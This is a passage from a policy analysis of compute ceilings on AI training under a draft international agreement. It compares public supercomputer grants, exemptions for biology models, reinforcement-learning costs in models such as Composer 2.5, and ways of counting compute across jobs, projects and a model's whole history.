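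The maximum in that mode depends on the machine. For MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, it is 4,644,864 GPU-hours per proposal, according to the copy of the call in Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*. The same call also limits use of that machine to 339,000 hours a month, so a project could use only about 4.1 million in a year.

| Grant | GPU-hours | FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation |
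|---|---|---|
| Entry level | Up to 5,000 | 7 × 10^21 |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 | 7 × 10^22 |
| Research projects at IT4Innovations | 20,000 to 90,000 | 3 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Large Scale, stated maximum on MareNostrum 5 | 4.6 million | 7 × 10^24 |
| EuroLingua-GPT, a special grant on MareNostrum 5 | 8.8 million | 1.3 × 10^25 |

(MareNostrum 5 has H100s. Some other EuroHPC machines, such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, have older chips, and an hour on those buys less.)

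The smaller grants fit within the MIRI draft's limits. At typical utilisation, an entry-level grant stays under 10^22 FLOP and a Fast Lane grant stays under 10^23, so a small company could adapt an open model with as much compute as it gets now. EuroHPC approves Fast Lane requests within four working days, but under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would also have to clear any job above about 7,000 H100-hours, so the company would wait longer for those jobs.

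A grant of 50,000 H100-hours could exceed the adaptation limit, because at full utilisation it comes to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. An operator who wanted to rule out a breach by counting hours alone would have to cut the grant to 28,000 hours.

The largest projects would conflict with these limits. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, and AI Sweden received the EuroLingua-GPT grant. Fraunhofer IAIS's *8.8 million GPU hours for multilingual LLMs* (2024) describes their plan for a family of open models covering the EU's 24 official languages, with smaller models of 7 to 34 billion parameters and larger ones of up to 180 billion. A 34-billion-parameter model would stay under the 10^24 ceiling if trained on up to 4.9 trillion tokens, but a 180-billion-parameter model trained on as much text as Falcon 180B would need nearly four times the compute the ceiling allows.

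Europe has since gone further. OpenEuroLLM (2025), another project to build open models for all the official languages, received over 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers. Part of that is for experiments with smaller models, and a project's total grant is weak evidence of the size of any one run. But EuroHPC JU (2026) also announced a competition whose winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for a year to train a single frontier model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. The winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), its model should perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities".

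A model like that would very likely need more than 10^24 FLOP. If the EU joined an agreement on MIRI's terms, it would have to cancel the project. The promise of access to a shared facility would give it little reason to join, because its own facility already offers more. European governments would find a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP much easier to accept. Even EuroLingua-GPT could have spent four fifths of its hours on one model without exceeding that ceiling.

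Public grants will probably keep growing. In July 2026 EuroHPC opened a call for "AI Gigafactories", much larger sites where it and several member states will jointly buy computing time (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call*, 2026).

### Exceptions for large but narrow models

An operator could keep the ceiling at 10^24 and still admit Evo 2 by exempting it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows such exemptions. The agreement's technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity its director-general considers safe. An exempt project could exceed 10^24 under supervision, or could presume approval if it fell between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China could each veto an exemption.

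The exception seems to leave out adaptation, since it mentions runs above the 10^24 FLOP ceiling but not adaptations above 10^23. A group of hospitals might get permission to pretrain a medical model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and yet have no clear way to use a tenth of that to improve an existing one. Further training of Evo 2 would face the same problem, because its developers finished the model before any agreement. The adaptation limit would allow it 410 billion tokens, about 4% of its original training data. The exception would be more useful if it covered both limits.

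The United States once took the opposite approach, setting a stricter reporting threshold for biological models than for others. Under President Biden's order, the threshold for biological models was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. Developers above it had to report on their cybersecurity, red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it do harm) and other ways they managed risk, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*.

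EDEN's developers use it to design treatments, so MIRI's exception for medical technology might let it exceed 10^24. Because EDEN learned from DNA, a rule like the American one would also apply to it at 10^23. The two rules are compatible as long as the lower figure only triggers a report. If that figure became a ceiling, the operator would have to refuse EDEN as a biology model and also admit it as a medically useful one.

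A lower figure has some merit, because a model trained only on biology may become dangerously skilled at it with much less compute than a chatbot would need. But the evidence suggests that compute is an especially poor measure of danger in this field. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, found that purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on specific tasks, and that the large models still had trouble predicting the effects of mutations in viruses.

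With Evo 2, the choice of data mattered more than the compute. Brixi and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. In tests, the model's predictions were unrelated to how well the proteins of human viruses work, and its attempts to write such proteins were effectively random. They warn that further training could undo this protection. Such training could be small enough to fall under every limit in the table.

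A biology ceiling of 10^23 would have blocked Evo 2 but allowed a small specialist model trained on the data that Evo 2's developers left out. Inspecting training data would do more good than such a ceiling. The MIRI draft gives inspectors access to the data for training runs above 10^22, and there is a good case for a lower threshold for biological sequences.

### Do exceptions bring back judgements about purpose?

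A compute limit is useful partly because an operator can apply it without deciding what a model is for. An exception for medicine would require that decision. Suppose a hospital network wants to pretrain a clinical assistant with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. An assistant for doctors has to read, reason and write, so the developers would probably train it on a great deal of general text alongside the medical records. Even if everyone involved were honest about the purpose, the result would be a general model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 that also knew a lot of medicine, which is the kind of model the ceiling is meant to prevent.

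An exception for DNA models doesn't have this problem, because the operator can define it by the data. Evo 2 takes in DNA and puts out DNA, so nobody can ask it to write software or plan a cyberattack, whatever its developers intend. The American order used this kind of test when it referred to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The operator could define exceptions for models of protein structures, weather records and crystal structures in the same way.

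Such a rule would hinder scientists relatively little. Hugging Face points out that training a separate model to predict protein structures, in a format that suits them, is easier and more efficient than adding the ability to a general-purpose chatbot. For many problems, researchers would have chosen a narrow model anyway.

Applicants could try to cheat by rewriting ordinary text in four letters and passing it off as DNA. Inspectors couldn't always catch this by looking the sequences up in a public database, because real DNA may be missing from it too. EDEN's training data, for example, came from a private collection with more than 10 billion genes new to science. But real genes have regular patterns that disguised English would lack, and inspectors could test a sample for them. They could also test the unfinished model, which the MIRI draft lets them request during training.

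Self-driving vehicles are a mixed case. A model that turns camera images into steering commands would pass a test based on data, but a driving system built on a large language model should fail it, even though both have the same purpose.

Safety evaluations are harder to judge because evaluators sometimes deliberately make a model more dangerous, fine-tuning it to find out what it could do if misused. Neither the purpose nor the training data would reassure an inspector, but the operator could keep the model inside the facility and delete it when the tests end.

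A mistaken exception to the ceiling could admit a frontier training run, and applicants with a great deal of money at stake would have a strong incentive to describe their models as medical. Public facilities routinely judge projects too, but with less at risk. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), reviewers score each application on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation, and a mistake wastes some machine time.

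The open-ended part of MIRI's clause, which covers anything the director-general considers safe, would attract the most pressure of this kind. The veto creates the opposite pressure, since either the United States or China could block an exemption that would help a rival's car industry. A short list of permitted data types, agreed in advance, would leave less to bargain over. The list would also be manageable, because only a handful of known scientific models have needed more than 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors could examine each new one closely.

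## Has reinforcement learning closed the gap between adaptation and frontier training?

A low limit for adaptation makes sense if adapting a model takes far less compute than building one, as it nearly always did until late 2024. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. According to Epoch AI, pretraining took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act.

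The assumption persists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeated the 1% figure in 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training "moderately compute-intensive". But the assumption predates reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, having developed it largely through reinforcement learning.

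OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a stage that began at 1% of pretraining would catch up within a year. Such growth couldn't last, because once reinforcement learning makes up most of the budget, it can only grow as fast as the budget does.

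### Why reinforcement learning costs so much

In ordinary fine-tuning, the training text exists before the job starts. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write most of its own.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on its open models, gives unusually detailed figures. Each training step starts with 1,568 tasks, mostly in coding. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, for a total of about 25,000. An attempt takes 110,000 to 150,000 tokens because the model reads files, runs programs and corrects its mistakes along the way. Tests and other models score the attempts. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts in each group of 16 more likely and the worse ones less likely. Xiaomi discards any group in which all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, because the model can't learn anything from comparing them.

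One step uses about 3 billion tokens, three times as many as the entire small fine-tuning job in the first table of FLOP figures. The updated model then begins a new set of attempts.

The arithmetic per token is only a little higher than in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token, one to check it against a reference copy of the model, and the usual forward and backward passes to learn from it. That makes about ten operations per parameter instead of six. (Many developers skip the reference copy, which brings the figure down to eight.)

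Reinforcement learning takes more chip time than its operation count suggests, because a model generates text one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip time for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.12 million H100-hours. Turning the base into a model that answers directly took another 7,100 hours, or 0.6% of the base model's total, while turning it into a reasoning model took 97,000 hours, or 8.6%. Generating attempts accounted for 87% of the energy in the reasoning model's training, and the chips that updated the parameters sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for attempts to arrive.

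The same job looks tiny in FLOP. The chips that updated the reasoning model processed 18.7 billion tokens, which comes to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP at eight operations per parameter per token. That is 1.4% of what 97,000 H100-hours could deliver at peak speed, although counting discarded attempts would raise the figure somewhat. If the base model's training ran at 40% utilisation, the reasoning stage added only about 0.3% to its FLOP. The old rule of thumb therefore still held for Olmo 3 when measured in FLOP, though it was badly wrong about chip time.

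An operator could therefore reach opposite decisions about this job, depending on how it estimates compute. Converting the job's GPU-hours at 40% utilisation gives 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the MIRI draft's adaptation limit. An estimate from its token count is half the level at which monitoring begins.

### What developers have spent, and what they got

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, or 3.75% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI puts it at a fifth, which would be about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly twice what H800s could deliver in 100,000 GPU-hours of 16-bit arithmetic at full utilisation, so the lower figure is much more plausible.

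R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. At 5% to 20% utilisation, the run took between 2 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP, so the MIRI draft would permit it, subject to approval and monitoring. The result isn't reassuring about how much a few per cent of extra compute can improve an existing model, which MIRI didn't measure.

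Xiaomi spent more, $2.6 million, on reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model, whose score on a test of long programming tasks rose from 58% to 73%. At $2 per H100-hour and 5% to 20% utilisation, that money buys between 2 × 10^23 and 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% to 12% of the model's pretraining compute. An estimate from token counts is much lower, about 3 × 10^22 FLOP for the 30 steps in Xiaomi's published timeline. The timeline may not cover the whole run, and very long attempts need more arithmetic than the simple rule predicts, but low utilisation, as seen in Olmo 3, probably also explains part of the difference.

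More compute brings smaller and smaller gains if the model and its training tasks stay the same. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, and found that results follow an S-shaped curve:

Share of the possible gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run that uses twice C_mid achieves two thirds of the gain, and a run that uses ten times C_mid achieves 91%. The researchers closely predicted the second half of a 100,000-hour run using only the first half.

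The performance at which the curve levels off depends on the method and the model. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the plateau from 52% to 61% of problems solved. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a larger model overtook a smaller one using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. A fixed adaptation limit would thus become more permissive as better base models became available.

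### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each of OpenAI's earlier GPT generations used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. The exact figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers a convincing explanation.

Before reasoning models, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Tripling post-training compute therefore added little to the total, and with reasoning methods it helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance after only $20 million of pretraining, which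 would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI could in principle have combined the new methods with a model as large as GPT-4.5. But larger models make experiments slower and more expensive, good training tasks were scarce, and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Experiments use a large share of the compute. In the Olmo 3 project, Morrison and colleagues found that trial runs and failures took more than 90% of the GPU-hours spent on reinforcement learning.

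Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again once developers had learned to use more of it productively in post-training. For a while, though, a ceiling set between the training compute of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

### Composer 2.5

GPT-5 shows that less pretraining can be enough. Composer 2.5 shows how large an adaptation can become.

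Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released Composer 2 in March 2026. After users noticed signs of another company's model in it, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

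Composer 2.5 followed in May, starting from the same Kimi model. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic training tasks as before, many of them made by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that this time 85% of the compute went to Cursor's own training. That is about 5.7 times the compute that went into the Kimi base model.

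Cursor hasn't published a FLOP figure, but Kimi's size gives a good estimate. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and then trained it on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5.

- Kimi K2: 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 15.5 × 10^12 = 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- Further training for Kimi K2.5: 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP
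- Cursor's training: 5.9 × 10^24 × 85/15 = 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate leaves out Moonshot's own reinforcement learning, which would raise it. The bigger uncertainty is how Cursor measured its 85%. If it converted GPU-hours to FLOP by assuming a generous utilisation, the true figure could be much lower. But according to Zhijian Jun's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, Cursor's chart gave Kimi K2 and the further training for K2.5 7.5% each. Those shares match the token counts, which suggests that Cursor was calculating in FLOP. The adaptation would fall below 10^25 FLOP only if Cursor's figure were more than three times too high.

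On this estimate, Cursor's adaptation of a downloaded model used nearly as much compute as the entire training of Llama 3.1 405B, and ten times as much as that of DeepSeek-V3. It also used 20 times as much as the pretraining of A.X K2, a newer large model that the Korean company SK Telecom trained from scratch. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters per token and about 8.2 trillion pretraining tokens, which comes to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

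The result was a model close to the frontier in one field, coding. Composer 2 had already scored 61% on Cursor's own coding benchmark, up from 36% for Kimi K2.5, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). On the public SWE-bench Multilingual test, it scored 73.7%, barely above Moonshot's reported 73.0% for Kimi, so some of the gain on Cursor's benchmark probably came from matching the training closely to Cursor's product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

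However, the 85% figure for Composer covers both reinforcement learning and the continued pretraining on code that Cursor did first, with no breakdown between them. Composer therefore shows that adaptation has reached the scale of large pretraining runs, but not that reinforcement learning alone has.

It also shows that such a job can be spread across several sites. Cursor generated attempts for Composer 2 on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, it sent those clusters only the changes to the parameters, which came to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. One facility could run the parameter updates while chips elsewhere generated most of the text, so it is important to settle whether the compute used to generate attempts counts toward the ceiling.

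### Longer thinking after a small run

A reinforcement-learning job can also improve a model's results more than its size suggests. It teaches the model to make good use of a long answer, so after training, users can get better results by letting the model think for longer.

Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. With o1 at its high setting, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test rose from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Using that compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

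The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to separate the two effects using charts that OpenAI published with o1. With 100 times as much compute for thinking, the model's AIME score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) doubts the figure because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because training methods have since improved. But it agrees that longer thinking is often cheaper for tasks that a model can already solve some of the time.

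Training ceilings don't cover that thinking, which also uses far too little compute to reach one. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. A model of Kimi K2.5's size could generate that much text with about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the MIRI draft's lowest limit. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million tokens for the same score. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year.

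An operator who approves a small reasoning job is therefore also approving whatever its users later get by running the model for longer. Longer thinking has limits, because some tasks require a model with more training. A limit on chips outside monitored facilities would also restrict how many copies of the model anyone could run at once, but it would do little to stop one group from running the model for a week on one hard problem.

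### Can "fine-tuning" still serve as a test?

Most adaptations are still small. Reasoning models haven't increased the compute needed to teach a chatbot about crop disease. But adaptations now vary enormously in size, as the table shows. The table includes three models from *Thomson* (2026), which describes further training of existing models for "sovereign AI", the sort of work a ministry might bring to a shared facility.

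| Adaptation | FLOP | Compared with the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^19 | 0.05% |
| Snowdon-1.0-Large, a run to change a model's values | 5.1 × 10^20 | 0.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning version, counted in tokens | 5 × 10^21 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2 to 7 × 10^22 | 20% to 70% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 3 × 10^22 to 9 × 10^23 | 30% to 9 times |
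| Thomson-1.0-Small | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 times |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 times |
| Kimi K2.5, from Kimi K2 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 29 times |
| Composer 2 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 180 times |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 330 times |

The largest adaptations now use about as much compute as the pretraining of some models that were near the frontier a year or two earlier, but still less than the largest training runs. Grok 4 took about 15 times as much compute as Cursor's training. Cursor said in May 2026 that it was already training a successor from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times Composer 2.5's total compute (*Introducing Composer 2.5*). A company that wants the strongest model it can get still has reason to pretrain a new one.

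A facility that admitted anything called fine-tuning would have admitted Composer 2.5. Such labels are also too loose to base a rule on. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement calls training on 15 trillion tokens "continued pretraining", while the technical paper, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the same training "joint pre-training". If the limit depended on the label, an applicant could choose the label with the higher limit. The EU avoids this by comparing a modification's compute with a third of the original model's, and the MIRI draft avoids it by setting the same compute limit for every adaptation.

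Any plausible adaptation limit would exclude Composer. R1-Zero is harder to exclude because it used about as much compute as two of the useful projects that a facility would want to admit: Alibaba's continued pretraining on mathematics, at 1.8 × 10^22, and the addition of a new language to a 70-billion-parameter model, at 4.2 × 10^22. R1-Zero's figure is so uncertain that only a limit below 2 × 10^22 would be sure to exclude it, and that would exclude the language project as well. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 would allow all three and exclude both Thomson models.

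## Should the limit apply to a job, a project or a model's whole history?

Thomson-1.0-Large's further training used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the MIRI draft's adaptation limit only if the training counts as a single run. If the developer had divided it into five equal jobs, each would have been under the limit. An operator setting a ceiling therefore also has to decide what it applies to. It could apply to each job, to everything a project does over a period, to the ratio between new training and the base model's training, or to all the compute behind a model.

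### Each job separately

A per-job ceiling is the easiest to enforce. The operator estimates the job's compute once, from the application, and stops the job if it runs past its allotted hours. The operator doesn't need to know where the base model came from or what the applicant ran last year.

Ten successive jobs of 10^23 FLOP on one model add up to 10^24 FLOP. Developers often train in stages, saving the parameters after one stage and loading them at the start of the next, so this can happen without any intent to cheat.

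Scher and colleagues' draft applies both of its training limits to single runs, and its article on training has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Its article on chips does address this kind of problem by forbidding states to break up a large cluster to escape monitoring, or to rotate small sets of chips between sites. For training, the draft relies on inspectors, who could refuse a tenth job on a model after seeing the previous nine. But applicants couldn't predict when that would happen, and no one has to report a run below 10^22.

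### A budget for each project

Public facilities such as EuroHPC's already grant GPU-hours by the project and let each project decide how to divide them. If an operator put a FLOP limit on the whole grant, an applicant couldn't get around it by splitting a run into five jobs, because all five would count toward the same limit. The operator already meters hours, so it would need few additional records.

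A project-wide limit is hard to set because most of a project's compute may not go into the model it keeps. In the Olmo 3 project, trial runs and failures took more than 90% of the GPU-hours spent on reinforcement learning. A team that worked the same way with a budget of 10^23 FLOP would have less than 10^22 left for its final run. To allow a final run of 10^23, the operator would need to grant about 10^24, and a less careful applicant could then spend all of it on one run.

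A budget restricts research that compares many small models most. Suppose a group trains 200 models to study how language models learn, each with 1 billion parameters and each on 100 billion tokens. Each run takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, far below any limit in the MIRI draft, but the whole project takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The MIRI draft could accidentally create the same problem. Scher and colleagues include "large-scale hyperparameter searches" in their definition of a training run. In these searches, a developer tries many settings, such as how far each training step moves the parameters, and keeps the best. If inspectors treated a whole search as one run, 50 trials of 3 × 10^21 FLOP on an existing model would exceed the adaptation limit before the main training began.

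A budget also ends with the grant, but the team still has the model. The team can train it further under a new grant the next year, or pass it to a partner that has its own budget.

### A share of the base model's compute

EU law already uses a relative measure. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. The company then has a provider's documentation, copyright and data-summary duties, but only for the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties that apply to such models.

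If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if that model posed systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it didn't.

The reason for using a share is that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If the new training updates the same parameters as the original training did, the rule amounts to this:

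6 × parameters × new tokens ≤ ⅓ × 6 × parameters × original tokens

The parameter count cancels out, so a modifier may use up to a third as many tokens as the original developer did, whatever the model's size. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 5 trillion tokens, compared with 41 billion under a fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP. In this sense, the rule treats large and small models equally, as the Commission wanted.

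As a ceiling, however, the rule would perversely let applicants add more training to stronger base models. A base model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could receive another 10^24, while one trained with 5 × 10^26 could receive about 1.7 × 10^26, more than four times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If the operator refused a large job on a weak model, the applicant could get the same job approved by switching to a strong one.

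The EU rule doesn't have this problem because it only determines who is responsible for a modified model. It also affects few companies so far. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

Setting the limit as a share of the original model's compute doesn't solve the problem of successive jobs either. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether a company's successive modifications count together towards the one-third threshold, and advises companies to keep track of them. If each modification were counted separately, and each new version became the "original" for the next, eight modifications of just under a third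 would multiply the total compute by about ten.

President Biden's executive order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward its 10^26 reporting threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) argue that it should count once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one job or several combined.

They derive the 15% from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Repeated measurements of that error vary by about 1%, so they look for a 2% improvement, which is large enough for them to be confident that it is real. That improvement requires compute to grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, an increase of 14.4%.

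The calculation assumes that further training works like more pretraining, so a 15% rule would miss large improvements made with much less compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took roughly 1% to 2% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and more than quadrupled the model's score on a mathematics competition. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of its pretraining compute.

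California's legislature tried a share and then a fixed figure. In a 2024 draft of SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, a fine-tuned model stopped counting as a derivative of the original once fine-tuning used more than 25% as much compute as the original training. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed this as a fair way to divide responsibility. The draft also required developers to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had reached 25%, which deals with missing compute figures better than the EU's fallback does.

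The final bill used 3 × 10^25 operations instead. Anyone who used at least that much compute and more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model. But Pistillo and Villalobos point out that fine-tuning would have counted only if the base model already exceeded 10^26 operations. A job the size of Composer 2.5 would therefore not have counted, because its base model was below that threshold.

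Here is what each share would allow for three sizes of base model:

| Compute behind the base model | 15% | 25% | One third | A fixed 10^23, as a share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 (about DeepSeek-V3) | 4.5 × 10^23 | 7.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 3% |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 5.7 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 0.3% |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 7.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 0.02% |

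A fixed ceiling becomes stricter relative to the base model as base models grow, which is appropriate if the ceiling is meant to hold back the strongest models.

The Biden administration combined a fixed limit with a percentage in an export rule it issued in January 2025. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule exempted models derived from published ones unless the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute behind the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The percentage would therefore have mattered only once an open model's training compute passed 10^26 operations, and from then on it would have raised the limit.

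A ceiling would have to use whichever figure was lower. With a fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP and a share of one third, the share would be lower only for base models trained with less than 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Those are the weakest models, so the share would add restrictions where they are least useful. A share makes more sense as a threshold that triggers new tests of a heavily modified model, and even then only if the fixed limit is well above 10^23.

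### Everything behind the model

A history total counts all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used for its base model and every earlier adaptation. The strictest version also includes the compute used to train any model that generated part of the training data, and any models that contributed to that one in turn, back to some starting date.

Two laws already use milder versions. California's current law, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is also cumulative, so a company's later training of its own model counts towards the total, even after release. If a developer starts from existing parameters, or merges several models by averaging their parameters, the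 Commission also counts the compute used to produce those parameters.

An earlier draft of the EU guidelines applied this approach more clearly to companies that modify other people's models. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* explains that a modifier could have acquired the systemic-risk duties if the original and new compute together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company spent 2 × 10^24 FLOP modifying a model that another company had trained with 9 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the draft would have covered the modifier. The final version drops that test, and because the new training used only 22% as much compute as the original, the modifier normally wouldn't become a provider at all.

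Nobody can lower the total compute counted over a model's whole history by dividing the work among jobs, projects or companies. That total is also a better guide to what the finished model can do than the FLOP count of the latest job.

The strict version would be very hard to apply. Many developers don't publish their training compute, and text from the web now includes a great deal that models wrote. A rule could exempt data that provably existed before a certain date, but a developer would still have to trace everything newer. It would also count a teacher's entire training against every student, even if the teacher had written only a few pages of the student's data. (The EU leaves out the teacher's own training.)

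A more basic objection is that counting a model's whole history under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would make any fine-tuning of a large open model illegal, because the base model alone exceeds the limit. The rule would even apply to some small models. If Qwen3-8B was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as Qwen3-32B, its pretraining took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. People could still use it, but any fine-tuned version would exceed the ceiling, even one trained on crop disease data in an afternoon on one machine.

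A threshold based on history causes less harm, since crossing it leads only to paperwork, but it can still cover far too many people. Pistillo and Villalobos note that Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models by the end of 2024, and that regulators couldn't realistically track them all. California's law seems to avoid this by defining a frontier developer, in AGORA's copy, as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach 10^26, which probably excludes a small company that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model.

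The best option for a ceiling is a separate fixed limit on adaptation, like the 10^23 FLOP in the MIRI draft. Compute used on existing models before the agreement takes effect doesn't count toward the limit, since no one can recall a published model. This makes the crop-disease project legal again. A large base model doesn't get a larger allowance, as it would if the limit were a share of its original training compute.

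The fixed limit also needs to apply to a running total. The operator would add up the compute used for all the adaptation that led to a model since the agreement began, whoever did it. Ten consecutive jobs of 10^23 would then reach the limit after the first job.

The limit should apply to the total compute used along a model's line of descent. If two hospitals each adapt the same base model, each adapted model has its own total. If they later merge the two models, the merged model's total is the sum of both. Trial runs that a team deletes don't count because they aren't part of any model's ancestry, so careful experimenters no longer use up their limit on failed runs. A model pretrained under the agreement is even simpler to handle, because the records cover it from the first step and the operator can count its full history toward the total.

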